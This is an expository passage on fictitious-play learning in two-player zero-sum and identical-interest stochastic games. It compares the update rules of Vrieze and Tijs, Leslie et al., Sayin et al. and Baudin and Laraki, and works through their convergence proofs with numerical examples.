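In step 4, players can revise their estimates even for action profiles that nobody chose, because they know the payoff function and the transition probabilities. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, call this knowledge a strong assumption. Without it, players would have to learn from the payoffs and transitions they observe. Either way, players do not need to know their opponent's payoffs, or even that the game is zero-sum.

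With only one state, every action leads to the same continuation payoff, so only the immediate payoff affects the choice of action and the rule reduces to ordinary fictitious play. Sayin and colleagues point out that in games with several states, the rule keeps two properties of ordinary fictitious play. A player who follows it learns to do as well as possible against an opponent whose strategy converges to a stationary one, and if both players' beliefs converge, they converge to an equilibrium.

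For their convergence theorem, Sayin and colleagues require all step sizes to lie between 0 and 1 and to satisfy

- Σ α_c = ∞ and Σ β_c = ∞,
- α_c → 0 and β_c → 0,
- β_c / α_c → 0.

If either sum were finite, the players could stop learning before they had corrected a bad starting belief or estimate. If the steps did not shrink, each new observation would move the beliefs by a fixed proportion, so the beliefs could never settle on a mixed action. The last condition makes the Q-estimates change ever more slowly relative to the beliefs. For example, α_c = 1/√(c + 1) and β_c = 1/(c + 1) satisfy all three conditions.

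The theorem also requires play to visit every state infinitely often, with probability one. This holds in the example because play leaves A with probability at least 1/4 whatever the players do, and then returns from B. It can fail in other games, when a player underrates a state and can avoid it forever.

### How the two estimates come apart

Suppose the players in the example start with the correct Q-functions, so player 1's estimates for A are those in the matrix above and player 2's are their negatives. Their initial beliefs are wrong, however, because each is certain that the other will use the first action in A. They use the step sizes just given.

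If each player is certain that the other will play the first action, player 1's best reply is to match it, which yields 3.2, so v̂¹(A) = 3.2. Player 2's best reply is the second action, which yields −0.2, so v̂²(A) = −0.2. The Q-estimates still sum to zero, but the continuation payoffs derived from them sum to 3.

These continuation payoffs then enter the Q-estimates. For the pair (first, first), player 1 computes a new payoff of

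1 + ½ (¾ × 5.4 + ¼ × 3.2) = 3.425,

while player 2 computes

−1 + ½ (¾ × (−5.4) + ¼ × (−0.2)) = −3.05.

With β = 1/2, player 1's estimate rises from 3.2 to 3.3125 and player 2's from −3.2 to −3.125, so their sum is now 0.1875. The sum is larger for each of the other three pairs, at 0.5625, because play is more likely to stay in A, where the players disagree.

The next table continues the calculation for a path on which play stays in A after the first round, moves to B after the second and then returns to A. Each belief is the probability assigned to the first action in A.

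| After round | State | Actions (player 1, player 2) | Belief about player 2 | Belief about player 1 | v̂¹(A) | v̂²(A) | Sum at A | Sum at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.200 | −0.200 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | A | first, second | 0.293 | 1.000 | 1.952 | 0.025 | 1.977 | 0.000 |
| 2 | A | second, second | 0.124 | 0.423 | 2.246 | −1.027 | 1.220 | 0.000 |
| 3 | B | none | 0.124 | 0.423 | 2.246 | −1.027 | 1.220 | 0.305 |
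| 4 | A | second, second | 0.062 | 0.211 | 2.383 | −0.588 | 1.794 | 0.305 |

In the third round the disagreement also appears at B, because B leads back to A, even though nobody chooses an action at B. In the fourth round the sum at A rises again. Player 2 has kept choosing the second action while player 1 has moved toward it, so player 2 would now gain more by switching.

As long as the Q-estimates sum to zero, the sum at A equals the total of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. Each player's continuation payoff is the payoff from both players' average actions plus that player's gain from switching, and the payoffs from the average actions cancel. The sum is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the beliefs form an equilibrium of the auxiliary game. At the start, player 1 has nothing to gain, and player 2 can gain 3 by switching, which raises its payoff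 from −3.2 to −0.2.

Each player privately computes their own estimates. Once these stop summing to zero, the auxiliary game is no longer zero-sum, and Robinson's theorem would not apply even if the payoffs stopped changing. Sayin and colleagues nevertheless prove that the sums tend to zero when the stage payoffs sum to zero. The sums also went to zero in their simulation of a game with three states, four actions per player in each state and a discount factor of 0.8.

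### Using the current average instead

The players could avoid the disagreement by computing continuation payoffs from both players' average actions, without assuming that anyone will switch to a best reply:

ṽⁱ(s) = Σ π̂¹(s, a¹) π̂²(s, a²) Qⁱ(s, a¹, a²),

where the sum runs over all action profiles. In the example, both beliefs start at the first action, so player 1's continuation payoff from A is 3.2 and player 2's is −3.2. If the Q-estimates start out summing to zero, they continue to do so in every round.

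With the current average, a single shared estimate is enough for both players. They do not have to communicate to maintain it. The frequencies of past actions are public, so two players who start from the same frequencies and opposite payoff estimates will always compute exactly opposite results. Starting with different estimates does little harm either. Let D(s) be the sum of the two players' continuation-payoff estimates in state s. The stage payoffs cancel, so an update replaces D(s) by

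(1 − β) D(s) + βγ Σ p(s′ | s, π̂) D(s′),

where p(s′ | s, π̂) is the chance of moving to s′ when both players use their average actions in s. Since γ is below 1, repeated updates in all states shrink any initial disagreement to zero. Baudin and Laraki prove a similar result for team games, in which the players' payoffs differ only by constants.

Sayin and colleagues consider the current average but reject it as unnatural, because players would have to form beliefs about their own strategies. In the second round of the example, player 1 has decided to play the second action but would still evaluate A as if player 1 were going to play the first. Leslie and colleagues use the current average and argue that the latest actions are only new information. In their view, the averages are the players' beliefs about behavior in a state, so they also give the best available estimate of the state's value.

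The best-reply maximum is closer to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a single decision-maker always evaluates the next state by its best action. But if all players receive the same stage payoff and have different beliefs about one another, they expect different amounts from their best replies, so their estimates stop being equal. Baudin and Laraki chose the current average partly to avoid this problem.

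### Why payoff estimates should change slowly

In the table above, v̂¹(A) starts at 3.2, more than twice the true value of 1.4, although player 1 began with the correct Q-function. Beliefs that have not yet settled can therefore produce very inaccurate continuation payoffs. If the players put these payoffs straight into their Q-estimates, they would change the auxiliary games in A and B and have to learn those games afresh.

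Two-timescale learning limits this damage. With step sizes of 1/√(c + 1) for beliefs and 1/(c + 1) for payoffs, the belief step is about 0.01 and the payoff step about 0.0001 around the 10,000th visit to a state. Over the next 100 visits, the players replace about 63 percent of the weight in their old beliefs with new observations, but move their payoff estimates only about 1 percent of the way toward their current targets. Around the millionth visit, replacing the same share of their beliefs takes 1,000 visits, during which the payoff estimates move only about 0.1 percent of the way.

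The payoff matrix thus barely changes while the beliefs adjust, so ordinary fictitious play has time to bring the beliefs close to an equilibrium of the current auxiliary game. When the payoff estimates update, the beliefs are nearly always close to equilibrium, so each continuation payoff is close to the minimax value of its auxiliary game. The slow updates then resemble repeated use of the Shapley operator, which replaces each continuation payoff by that minimax value and recomputes the Q-function. Because the payoff steps have an infinite sum, the estimates can still eventually move any distance.

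Leslie and colleagues assume that players are unable or unwilling to solve the system of equations needed to compute what the whole game is worth under their beliefs about every state. Recalculating once would not be enough, since changing the continuation payoffs changes the auxiliary games that produced them. Leslie and colleagues argue that it is sensible for such players to move gradually toward better values.

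Both Leslie and colleagues and Sayin and colleagues also cite evolutionary game theory models in which preferences change more slowly than behavior. This analogy makes the assumption more familiar, but the theorems do not depend on it.

It is not clear how essential the separation is. For a continuous-time version of their process in zero-sum games, Baudin and Laraki prove that when payoff estimates and beliefs update at comparable speeds, the remaining error is at most a constant times the ratio of the two speeds. The actual error may be smaller. In discrete time, they obtain exact convergence by halving the ratio at times that can be computed in advance. In identical-interest games, their process converges even when both speeds are the same. A single speed is convenient in practice because payoff estimates that change very slowly take a long time to recover from poor initial values.

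### Related rules

The oldest rule of this kind is due to Vrieze and Tijs (1982), in *Fictitious play applied to sequences of games and discounted stochastic games*. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, sets it out as a method for solving zero-sum games. For every state s, the method keeps one running total for each of player 1's actions, with the largest total determining player 1's next choice, and one for each of player 2's actions, with the smallest determining player 2's. It also keeps a single estimate V(s), which both players use. The totals must start above the true value of the state. In step n, the method sets

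Vₙ(s) = min { (largest of player 1's totals) / n, Vₙ₋₁(s) },

and then adds the payoffs from the new auxiliary games to the totals.

In the example, player 1 can earn at most 4.7 per step, or 9.4 in total, so 9.4 is a safe starting value for both states. If both players choose their first action in step 1, the estimate for A is 9.4 in that step, 7.55 in the next and about 6.04 in the third, and it continues to fall towards 1.4. The minimum in the formula prevents the estimate from rising, and Vrieze shows that it never falls below the true value. The estimate therefore converges, and so do the payoffs of the auxiliary games. Vrieze extends Robinson's theorem to convergent sequences of matrices and uses this to obtain the value of the game and optimal strategies. The method needs no second step size because the estimates converge without one.

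Vrieze also describes a mirror-image version that approaches the value from below, so the two versions together give an interval that always contains the true value. Each step requires only finding the largest or smallest number in a few lists, whereas Shapley's iteration has to solve a matrix game in every state. As an account of learning, the method has other weaknesses besides its one-sided shared estimate. The players must start with estimates that are too high, and their totals keep old payoffs as they were first computed, even after the estimates behind them have changed. In the rule of Sayin and colleagues, a player instead applies the latest payoff estimates to the entire record of past actions.

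Leslie and colleagues work in continuous time with one shared estimate u(s) of player 1's payoff from each state. Let f(s) be player 1's payoff in the auxiliary game at s when both players use their current mixed actions and u supplies the continuation payoffs. The estimate and the mixed actions then change at the rates

u̇(s) = (f(s) − u(s)) / t and π̇ⁱ(s) = bⁱ(s) − πⁱ(s),

where bⁱ(s) is a best reply in the auxiliary game. Strategies adjust at a constant rate, while the payoff estimates slow down as 1/t. The players adjust their strategies in every state at every moment, so the equations do not describe actual play, in which only one state is current.

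For this reason, Leslie and colleagues add a version in which play moves through the states at random times, at rates that depend on the players' actions. The players best-respond and update their beliefs only in the current state, but they still update u in all states. Nobody observes continuation payoffs directly, so the players need not wait for a visit to revise them. This version does describe behavior in a game, though one played in continuous time. Leslie and colleagues assume that play can move from any state to any other in a single transition, whatever the players do, so no state goes unvisited for long.

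Baudin and Laraki carry this approach over to discrete rounds. They also store one continuation payoff per state, where Sayin and colleagues store a value for every action profile, and they build the auxiliary game from these continuation payoffs whenever they need it. After round n, the estimate for each state becomes

uₙ₊₁(s) = uₙ(s) + βₙ (fₙ(s) − uₙ(s)), with βₙ = wₙ / (w₀ + … + wₙ).

The weights wₙ are positive, at most 1 and never increasing, and the steps βₙ must sum to infinity. Therefore, βₙ is at most 1/(n + 1), so the payoff estimates never move faster than the beliefs.

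With equal weights, u(s) is a plain average of past auxiliary-game payoffs and changes at the same speed as the beliefs. With weights 1/(n + 1), the payoff step is roughly 1/(n ln n). This matches the continuous-time process of Leslie and colleagues, because n rounds with belief steps of 1/n advance the continuous clock by about ln n. Slower updating keeps the auxiliary games stable, but it gives the oldest payoffs the most weight, although players who know that their early beliefs were poor might be expected to do the opposite.

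The rule has two versions. In the asynchronous version, the players choose an action only in the current state and update their beliefs only for that state, with step size 1/c on its cth visit, but they update the payoff estimates for all states in every round. In the synchronous version, the players choose an action for every state in every round and update all their beliefs and payoff estimates.

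| Rule | Continuation-payoff estimates | How players compute them | What players update in each step | Speed of payoff estimates relative to beliefs | Behavior or algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vrieze and Tijs | Shared | Player 1's best-reply maximum, never allowed to rise | Everything, in all states | No separate step size | Algorithm |
| Leslie and colleagues, main process | Shared | Current average | Everything, in all states | Ever slower | Idealized process, not play |
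| Leslie and colleagues, with a current state | Shared | Current average | Beliefs in the current state, payoffs in all states | Ever slower | Behavior, in continuous time |
| Sayin and colleagues | Private | Best-reply maximum | Beliefs and payoffs in the current state | Ever slower | Behavior |
| Baudin and Laraki, synchronous | Shared if starting values agree | Current average | Everything, in all states | Equal or slower | Algorithm |
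| Baudin and Laraki, asynchronous | Shared if starting values agree | Current average | Beliefs in the current state, payoffs in all states | Equal or slower | Behavior |

Baudin and Laraki classify a rule as behavior if it selects an action in the current state using only the past states and actions the players have seen. The synchronous version does not qualify, because it uses the actions that players would have taken in states they were not in. It could describe players who do not know the current state and must commit to an action for each one, or a simulation run before play begins. Its advantage is that it converges in identical-interest games even if some states are never reached, because it does not depend on the path of play. For the asynchronous version, Baudin and Laraki assume that there is some number of steps after which play can be in any state, wherever it started and whatever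 the players did. The two-state example meets this condition with two steps.

The players could also update both beliefs and payoffs only in the current state, as Sayin and colleagues have them do, but use the current average. Payoff estimates for rarely visited states could then be badly out of date, and players in other states would rely on them whenever an action might lead to those states. Baudin and Laraki mention this variant as an extension of their work. Baudin (*Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical Interest Stochastic Games*, 2021) had already proved that three continuous-time generalizations of the process of Leslie and colleagues converge in identical-interest games, each under different assumptions.

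## Why beliefs converge in two-player zero-sum games

Sayin and colleagues prove that their rule, which Robinson's theorem does not cover, converges in two-player zero-sum stochastic games. If both players follow the rule and the earlier conditions on step sizes and on visits to every state hold, then with probability one the players' Q-estimates converge to Q¹∗ and Q²∗, the Q-functions that all stationary equilibria of the game share, and their beliefs approach equilibrium.

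The proof relies on beliefs changing much faster than the players' payoff estimates, called Q-estimates. While the Q-estimates barely move, the beliefs adjust until the two players' continuation payoffs at each state sum to little more than the remaining disagreement between their Q-estimates. Discounting then shrinks this disagreement to zero. After that, the Q-estimates behave like Shapley's iteration for computing the value of the game.

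### Holding the payoffs still

On the cth visit to a state, each Q-estimate moves by β_c times the difference between its target and its old value, which is the same as

α_c × (β_c / α_c) × (target − old estimate).

Stage payoffs are finite and γ is below 1, so the estimates and targets stay within fixed bounds, and everything after the first α_c tends to zero. If time advances by α_c at each visit to the state, beliefs keep moving at an ordinary speed while the speed of the payoff estimates tends to zero. Time measured this way grows without bound, because play keeps returning to the state and the belief steps have an infinite sum.

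Other states affect the current one only through continuation payoffs, which enter through the same vanishing term. It is therefore possible to study each state by itself, with fixed payoff matrices Q¹ and Q². In the limit of small steps, the beliefs follow the best-response dynamics

π̇¹ = b¹ − π¹ and π̇² = b² − π²,

where b¹ is a best reply to π² under Q¹, and b² is a best reply to π¹ under Q². Here π¹ stands for player 2's belief about player 1, and π² for player 1's belief about player 2.

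A 2005 theorem by Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin connects these equations to actual play. If the equations have a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until it reaches zero and then stays there, that quantity also tends to zero in the original process with discrete rounds. The remaining step is to find such a function.

### Harris's function

In 1998 Christopher Harris found one for zero-sum games with fixed payoffs. It adds up what the two players expect from their best replies:

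V = Q¹(b¹, π²) + Q²(π¹, b²),

where Q¹(b¹, π²) is player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses b¹ and player 2 uses π². This is the sum of the continuation payoffs v̂¹(s) + v̂²(s) in the two-state example. As the example showed, this sum is zero only in equilibrium when Q¹ and Q² sum to zero, and otherwise positive.

To see how V changes, consider its first term. As π² moves toward b², the payoff of each of player 1's actions changes. The maximum changes at the same rate as the payoff of the action that currently attains it, so

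d/dt Q¹(b¹, π²) = Q¹(b¹, b²) − Q¹(b¹, π²).

This holds except at isolated moments such as those when the best reply switches. By the same reasoning, the second term changes at the rate Q²(b¹, b²) − Q²(π¹, b²). Adding the two gives

dV/dt = −V + Q¹(b¹, b²) + Q²(b¹, b²).

In a zero-sum game the last two terms cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −V. V then shrinks to zero from any starting point.

State A of the two-state example shows this. Beliefs are again the probability that the other player uses the first action, which is 0.4 for both players in equilibrium. If the correct payoffs are held fixed and each player starts out certain that the other will use the first action, the continuous-time path begins as follows.

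| Time | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Belief about player 2, at the end | Belief about player 1, at the end | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 0–0.92 | first | second | 0.400 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 0.92–1.83 | second | second | 0.160 | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| 1.83–2.17 | second | first | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| 2.17–2.34 | first | first | 0.496 | 0.400 | 0.288 |

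Player 1's belief about player 2 reaches 0.4 at time 0.92 and then moves away, because player 2 still has a reason to use the second action. A belief can therefore move further from its equilibrium value for a while, even though V falls throughout at exactly the rate the equation gives.

### When the two estimates disagree

With private estimates, the last two terms need not cancel. Let E(a) = Q¹(a) + Q²(a) be the disagreement about action profile a in the current state. The equation becomes

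dV/dt = −V + E(b¹, b²),

and V rises whenever the disagreement at the current pair of best replies exceeds V.

If E is the same number c for every action profile, the beliefs still approach equilibrium. V tends to c instead of zero, but adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not affect that player's choices. However, the disagreement usually differs between action profiles, as it did after the first round of the two-state example.

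In principle, estimates that disagree in this way could form any game, including Shapley's 3×3 game, where E is 1 in the six cells of the cycle and 0 in the other three. V is 2/3 at the equilibrium, but on the cycle the beliefs never settle and the best replies always fall in a cell where E is 1, so dV/dt = 1 − V and V approaches 1.

Sayin and colleagues therefore do not try to prove that beliefs reach an equilibrium of every auxiliary game that might arise along the way. They subtract a multiple of the disagreement from V and ignore negative results:

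W = max{ 0, V − λ‖E‖ },

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute value of any entry of E, and λ is a constant with λ > 1 and γλ < 1. Such a constant always exists because γ is below 1. For γ = 0.8, any number between 1 and 1.25 will do.

On the fast timescale E is fixed, so V − λ‖E‖ changes at the same rate as V. If there is any disagreement, E(b¹, b²) is smaller than λ‖E‖, and therefore

d/dt (V − λ‖E‖) < −(V − λ‖E‖).

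The right-hand side is negative when V is above λ‖E‖ and zero when the two are equal. V thus falls whenever it is above that level, and once below, it cannot cross back. Without any disagreement, W is the same as Harris's function. In both cases W is a Lyapunov function, and in actual play

v̂¹(s) + v̂²(s) ≤ λ‖E(s)‖ + a vanishing error

in every state s.

This result is much weaker than convergence to equilibrium. In the Shapley's game example, the beliefs can still cycle forever under it, since V approaches 1 and λ‖E‖ is more than 1. But it does keep the players' expectations from exceeding the existing disagreement by more than a fixed factor, which is enough.

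### Why the disagreement disappears

When the players update their Q-estimates for the current state, the stage payoffs cancel in the sum. The new disagreement about action profile a is

(1 − β) E(s, a) + βγ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [v̂¹(s′) + v̂²(s′)].

Let m be the largest absolute disagreement in any state. The sum in brackets is at most λm plus the vanishing error. It is also at least −m, since each player expects at least as much from a best reply as from their average action. Each update therefore moves the disagreement toward a number whose absolute value is at most γλm, apart from the vanishing error. The condition γλ < 1 matters here because the multiple of ‖E‖ has to be large enough to control V but small enough for discounting to outweigh it.

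Take γ = 1/2 and λ = 1.2, and suppose that no disagreement exceeds 1 from some round on. Every update then moves an entry toward a target of at most about 0.6. Play visits every state infinitely often and the payoff steps have an infinite sum, so all entries eventually fall to about 0.6 or less. From then on every target is at most about 0.36, and repeating the argument brings the bound down to zero. The players can update one state at a time and visit some states far more often than others, as long as they update every entry enough before the next, tighter bound applies. Tsitsiklis developed this kind of argument in 1994 to study Q-learning with irregular updates.

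The disagreement can still grow for long stretches early on, as it did in the two-state example, because the bound on V holds only after the beliefs have had time to adjust. The argument also depends directly on the zero-sum assumption, because every update would add new disagreement if the stage payoffs did not cancel.

### Why the estimates reach the right values

Once the disagreement is gone, each player's continuation payoff has to be close to the minimax value of the player's own auxiliary game. A best reply to any belief earns at least the minimax value, so v̂¹(s) cannot be below it. Player 2's estimate gives a bound from the other side. If player 1 used the average action that player 2 expects, player 2 could get at most v̂²(s) by player 2's own reckoning. Player 1 could therefore guarantee at least −v̂²(s), less the disagreement about payoffs. Together,

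0 ≤ v̂¹(s) − val[Q̂¹(s)] ≤ v̂¹(s) + v̂²(s) + ‖E(s)‖.

At the start of the two-state example, the continuation payoffs 3.2 and −0.2 place the minimax value between 0.2 and 3.2. Since both terms on the right tend to zero, the width of this interval also tends to zero. The same argument applies to player 2.

The payoff updates now nearly follow the Shapley operator T, which for player 1 is

(TQ)(s, a) = r¹(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) val[Q(s′)].

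By Shapley's contraction argument, each application of T multiplies the largest difference between two Q-functions by at most γ, and the only fixed point of T is Q¹∗.

In the two-state example, where γ is 1/2, the true continuation payoffs are 1.4 in A and 5.4 in B. Suppose someone starts from 0 in both states and repeatedly replaces each continuation payoff by the minimax value of its auxiliary game:

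| Step | State A | State B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.400 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.700 | 1.400 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 4.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 1.088 | 5.107 | 0.312 |
| 4 | 1.247 | 5.244 | 0.156 |

Each step at least halves the largest error. The learning rule moves only a fraction β of the way in the same direction, and only in the current state:

Q̂¹(s, a) ← (1 − β) Q̂¹(s, a) + β [(TQ̂¹)(s, a) + a vanishing error].

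Let m now be the largest error in any of player 1's Q-estimates. Each update moves an error toward a number whose absolute value is at most γm plus a term that goes to zero. The errors therefore shrink to zero by the argument used for the disagreements, which completes the proof for the payoff estimates.

In the three-state simulation, Sayin and colleagues drew payoffs and transitions at random, in a way that gave players reasons to prefer some states to others. The belief step was 1/(1 + c)^0.51 and the payoff step was 1/(1 + c), where c counts visits to the state. The payoff step was therefore about 0.10 times the belief step at the 100th visit and 0.011 times at the 10,000th. In all three states, the players' continuation payoffs approached the equilibrium values. A second version, in which the players had to learn the payoffs and transitions from experience, converged more slowly and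 with more noise.

### One equilibrium or a set of equilibria

Sayin and colleagues state in their theorem that the beliefs converge to "some stationary equilibrium", but their proof gives a slightly weaker result when there is more than one equilibrium. It shows that v̂¹(s) tends to the true value of state s for player 1, so in the limit player 1 cannot expect more than that value against the belief about player 2. Every limit point of this belief is therefore an optimal mixed action for player 2, and the same holds with the players reversed. The proof does not rule out that the belief keeps moving between several optimal mixed actions.

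Such movement can occur when all stage payoffs are zero and the players' Q-estimates start at zero. Every action is then always a best reply, and the theorem holds however players break ties. A player with two actions could use the first once, the second twice, the first four times, the second eight times, and so on. With a belief step of 1/(c + 1), which satisfies the theorem's conditions if the payoff steps are small enough, the opponent's belief would swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

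This example relies on an odd way of breaking ties, but Moon's one-state zero-sum game, described earlier, does not. In general, beliefs converge only to the set of stationary equilibria. They converge to a point if there is only one equilibrium, as in the two-state example, where both beliefs about state A approach 2/5.

The difference matters little in practice in a zero-sum game, because all equilibria give the same values and any optimal strategy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for player 2. Beliefs that keep moving within the set of equilibria therefore remain an equally good guide to optimal play.

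### Simpler proofs with a shared estimate

Much of this work is unnecessary if both players use the same continuation payoffs. The auxiliary games then always sum to zero, so the proof can use Harris's function or Robinson's theorem without correction.

The argument is especially short for the method of Vrieze and Tijs, whose shared estimate falls to some limit V(s) in each state without ever passing below the true value. In each auxiliary game, the largest of player 1's totals, divided by the number of steps, converges to the minimax value of the limiting game. The estimate is never above this average, so in the limit

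V(s) ≤ val[ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

for every state. Repeatedly replacing V by the right-hand side can then only raise it, and this process leads to the true value, so V is at most the true value. It is also at least the true value, so the two are equal.

Leslie and colleagues cannot rely on a monotone estimate, since theirs may move in either direction. They use its slowness instead. The estimate u(s) changes at the rate (f(s) − u(s))/t, where f(s) is again player 1's payoff from the current mixed actions, and this rate tends to zero because f and u are bounded. A change of ε in the continuation payoffs changes each entry of the auxiliary game by at most γε. It can raise one player's best-reply payoff and the other's by that amount, so

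dV/dt ≤ −V + 2γ max |u̇|,

where the maximum is over states. Since u̇ tends to zero, V does too, and f(s) approaches the minimax value of the auxiliary game at s.

It remains to show that u approaches this value as well. In the state where the gap between them is largest, with size G, u moves toward the minimax value at a rate of about G/t. The minimax value may move away at the same time because the continuation payoffs are changing in every state, but at a rate of no more than about γG/t. The gap therefore closes at a rate of at least about (1 − γ)G/t. Since the integral of 1/t is infinite, the gap tends to zero, and when it is zero u solves Shapley's equations. This argument extends one that Guillaume Vigeral published in 2010 for a process in which players compute the minimax values exactly.

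Leslie and colleagues point out that their proof uses best replies only to show that V tends to zero. Any other way of adjusting strategies that makes V tend to zero in the slowly changing auxiliary games would also lead to the value of the stochastic game.

The proof for the version in which play moves between states needs one more step, because V falls in a state only while play is there. Leslie and colleagues prove that, whatever the players do, play very probably spends at least a required amount of time in every state over any long enough period. It follows that for any tolerance μ and large enough t, there is a probability greater than 1 − μ that, from time μt to time t, the estimates stay within μ of the values and the beliefs stay within μ of the equilibrium set. This is somewhat weaker than convergence with probability one.

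### Payoff estimates that do not slow down

All of these proofs need the payoff estimates to settle down before, or more slowly than, the beliefs. Baudin and Laraki examine what happens when they do not. In continuous time, suppose that beliefs adjust at a constant rate in all states and that the shared estimate follows

u̇(s) = κ (f(s) − u(s)),

where κ is the speed of payoff estimates relative to beliefs. If M is an upper limit on the absolute values of f and u, then u̇ is at most 2κM, and the inequality for V becomes

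dV/dt ≤ −V + 4γκM.

The inequality eventually forces V down to about 4γκM, but no lower. The beliefs track a moving target and may remain some distance behind it. This lag produces the error bound mentioned earlier, a constant times κ, which also limits the possible long-run gains from switching strategies. When κ tends to zero, as in the process of Leslie and colleagues, so does the error.

The constant is large: the proof gives a remaining gap between u and f of up to 128κM/(1 − γ), which is 640κM for γ = 0.8. To guarantee a gap of at most one percent of M, κ can be at most 1/64,000. The bound is far too loose in a game with only one state, because a change in u adds the same amount to every entry of the matrix and so leaves V unaffected. Errors can persist only when changes in the estimates make some actions more or less attractive relative to others.

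Baudin and Laraki state that the constant depends only on the discount factor and the stage payoffs. In the asynchronous version, it should also depend on how often play visits the least visited state, because beliefs there adjust more slowly. If q is the lowest rate at which the beliefs for any state update, then −V in the inequality becomes −qV, and the limit on V rises to 4γκM/q.

For discrete time, Baudin and Laraki use a halving schedule in which the players start with κ = 1, keep it fixed until round T(κ), then halve it, and repeat this indefinitely. Each stage is long enough for the process to come within an error proportional to the current κ, so the errors tend to zero as κ does. The schedule uses stages because the form of the theorem that Baudin and Laraki use to connect discrete rounds to continuous time requires a fixed κ.

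With this schedule, the synchronous and asynchronous versions both converge with probability one to the set of stationary equilibria in zero-sum games. The asynchronous version again requires that play can reach every state whatever the players do. The schedule is somewhat inconvenient because, to compute T(κ), players need bounds on the payoffs and on how often play visits each state. The proof treats the asynchronous case only briefly, where the time a stage needs depends on the random order in which play visits the states.

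### Players who learn at different speeds

The cancellation in Harris's function also requires both players to update their beliefs at the same rate. If player 1 updates twice as fast as player 2, then Q¹(b¹, b²) has twice the weight of Q²(b¹, b²) in dV/dt, and the two no longer cancel even when the payoffs sum to zero. Two people who learn independently have no particular reason to choose the same step sizes, so this requirement limits how well the theorem describes behavior.

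*On The Heterogeneity Of Independent Learning Dynamics In Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin and Cetiner, 2021) relaxes it with a different Lyapunov function, proving convergence when the discount factor γ is below the product of the ratios of the players' step sizes. With equal step sizes the product is 1, so the condition always holds. If the ratios were 0.9 for beliefs and 0.9 for payoff estimates, γ would have to be below 0.81. The condition therefore requires more patient players to learn at more similar speeds.

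*Convergence Of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics In Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Yalin, 2023) describes families of learning rules, including fictitious play, that commonly converge even if the players differ in their learning rates, in how much they see of each other's actions, and in whether they know the payoffs and transitions.

### Nearly zero-sum payoffs

The proof also gives some information about games that are only approximately zero-sum. Let d be the largest absolute value of r¹(s, a) + r²(s, a) in any state and for any action profile. Sayin and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions as before, the long-run error in each player's Q-estimates is at most

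d(1 + γ) / [γ(1 − γ)²].

For γ = 0.8 this is 56.25d.

The proof shows how the bound arises. Each update can now add up to d to the disagreement between the Q-estimates. Discounting limits the total to d/(1 − γ), or 5d, in the long run. The difference between a player's continuation payoff and the minimax value of the auxiliary game is then at most 11.25d. This error recurs in every later step, and the published formula divides it by 1 − γ to get 56.25d. But the error is discounted before it enters the Q-estimates, so the argument gives 45d. Since λ is used only in the proof and doesn't affect play, it can also be set arbitrarily close to 1, which reduces the bound to 40d.

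All of these bounds are loose unless d is small. If stage payoffs lie between −1 and 1, all Q-values eventually lie between −5 and 5, so the error cannot then exceed 10. The published bound is therefore informative only when d is below about 0.18. With d = 0.01, it limits the error to about 0.56.

The error is measured against Qⁱ∗, which in a zero-sum game is player i's Q-function in equilibrium. In a nearly zero-sum game, Qⁱ∗ is the fixed point of player i's own Shapley operator, which assumes that the opponent will try to minimize player i's payoff from the next step on. The opponent in such a game has slightly different interests, so Qⁱ∗ need not correspond to any equilibrium.

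Suppose a game has one state and two actions per player, both players receive 0.05 when they choose the same action and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.8. The deviation d is 0.1. Against a hostile opponent, a player can guarantee only 0.025 per step, or 0.125 in total, so Qⁱ∗ is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.15 when the actions match. But if each player starts out certain that the other will choose the first action, both choose it forever and each gets 0.25 in total. Their Q-estimates for that pair of actions converge to 0.25, which is correct for the equilibrium they have reached but exceeds Qⁱ∗ by d.

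## Games in which all players share one payoff

In an identical-interest game, all players receive the same stage payoff r(s, a). Their interests don't conflict, but they still have to coordinate and may do so poorly. Monderer and Shapley proved that fictitious play converges when the game has a single state. Baudin and Laraki extended this result to any finite number of states, using payoff estimates computed from the players' current average actions. An earlier result by Perkins required restrictions on the structure of the equilibria.

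### Several equilibrium values

In a simple example with one state, two players each choose A or B. Both receive 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A player who believes the other plays A with probability q expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B, so A is better only if q is above 1/3. If both players start with q below 1/3, both play B. Each round of B lowers q further, so they play B forever and receive half of what they would get if both played A. Neither can gain by switching alone, so fictitious play has converged to an equilibrium.

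If one player starts with a belief x above 1/3 and the other with a belief y below 1/3, the first plays A and the second plays B until one of them switches. In continuous time, both end up playing B if 2x + y is below 1, and A if it is above 1. For example, when y is 0.1, they end up at B if x is 0.4 and at A if x is 0.6.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and the expected payoff is 2/3. The zero-sum proof relied on every equilibrium of an auxiliary game having the same value. Here the values are 2, 1 and 2/3, so we cannot infer the state's value just from knowing that beliefs are close to some equilibrium.

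The contraction argument also fails. Suppose that, counting continuation payoffs, both players get 0.99 when player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, and the other three payoffs are as before. Both choosing B is still an equilibrium, worth 1. If a slightly higher continuation payoff raises the 0.99 to 1.01, A becomes better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and the only equilibrium left is the one worth 2. A change of 0.02 in the continuation payoffs has changed the equilibrium payoff by 1, whereas a minimax value never changes by more than the largest change in a matrix entry. The contraction argument would work for a planner who always picked the cell with the highest payoff, but learners cannot choose which equilibrium their beliefs approach.

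### The convergence theorem

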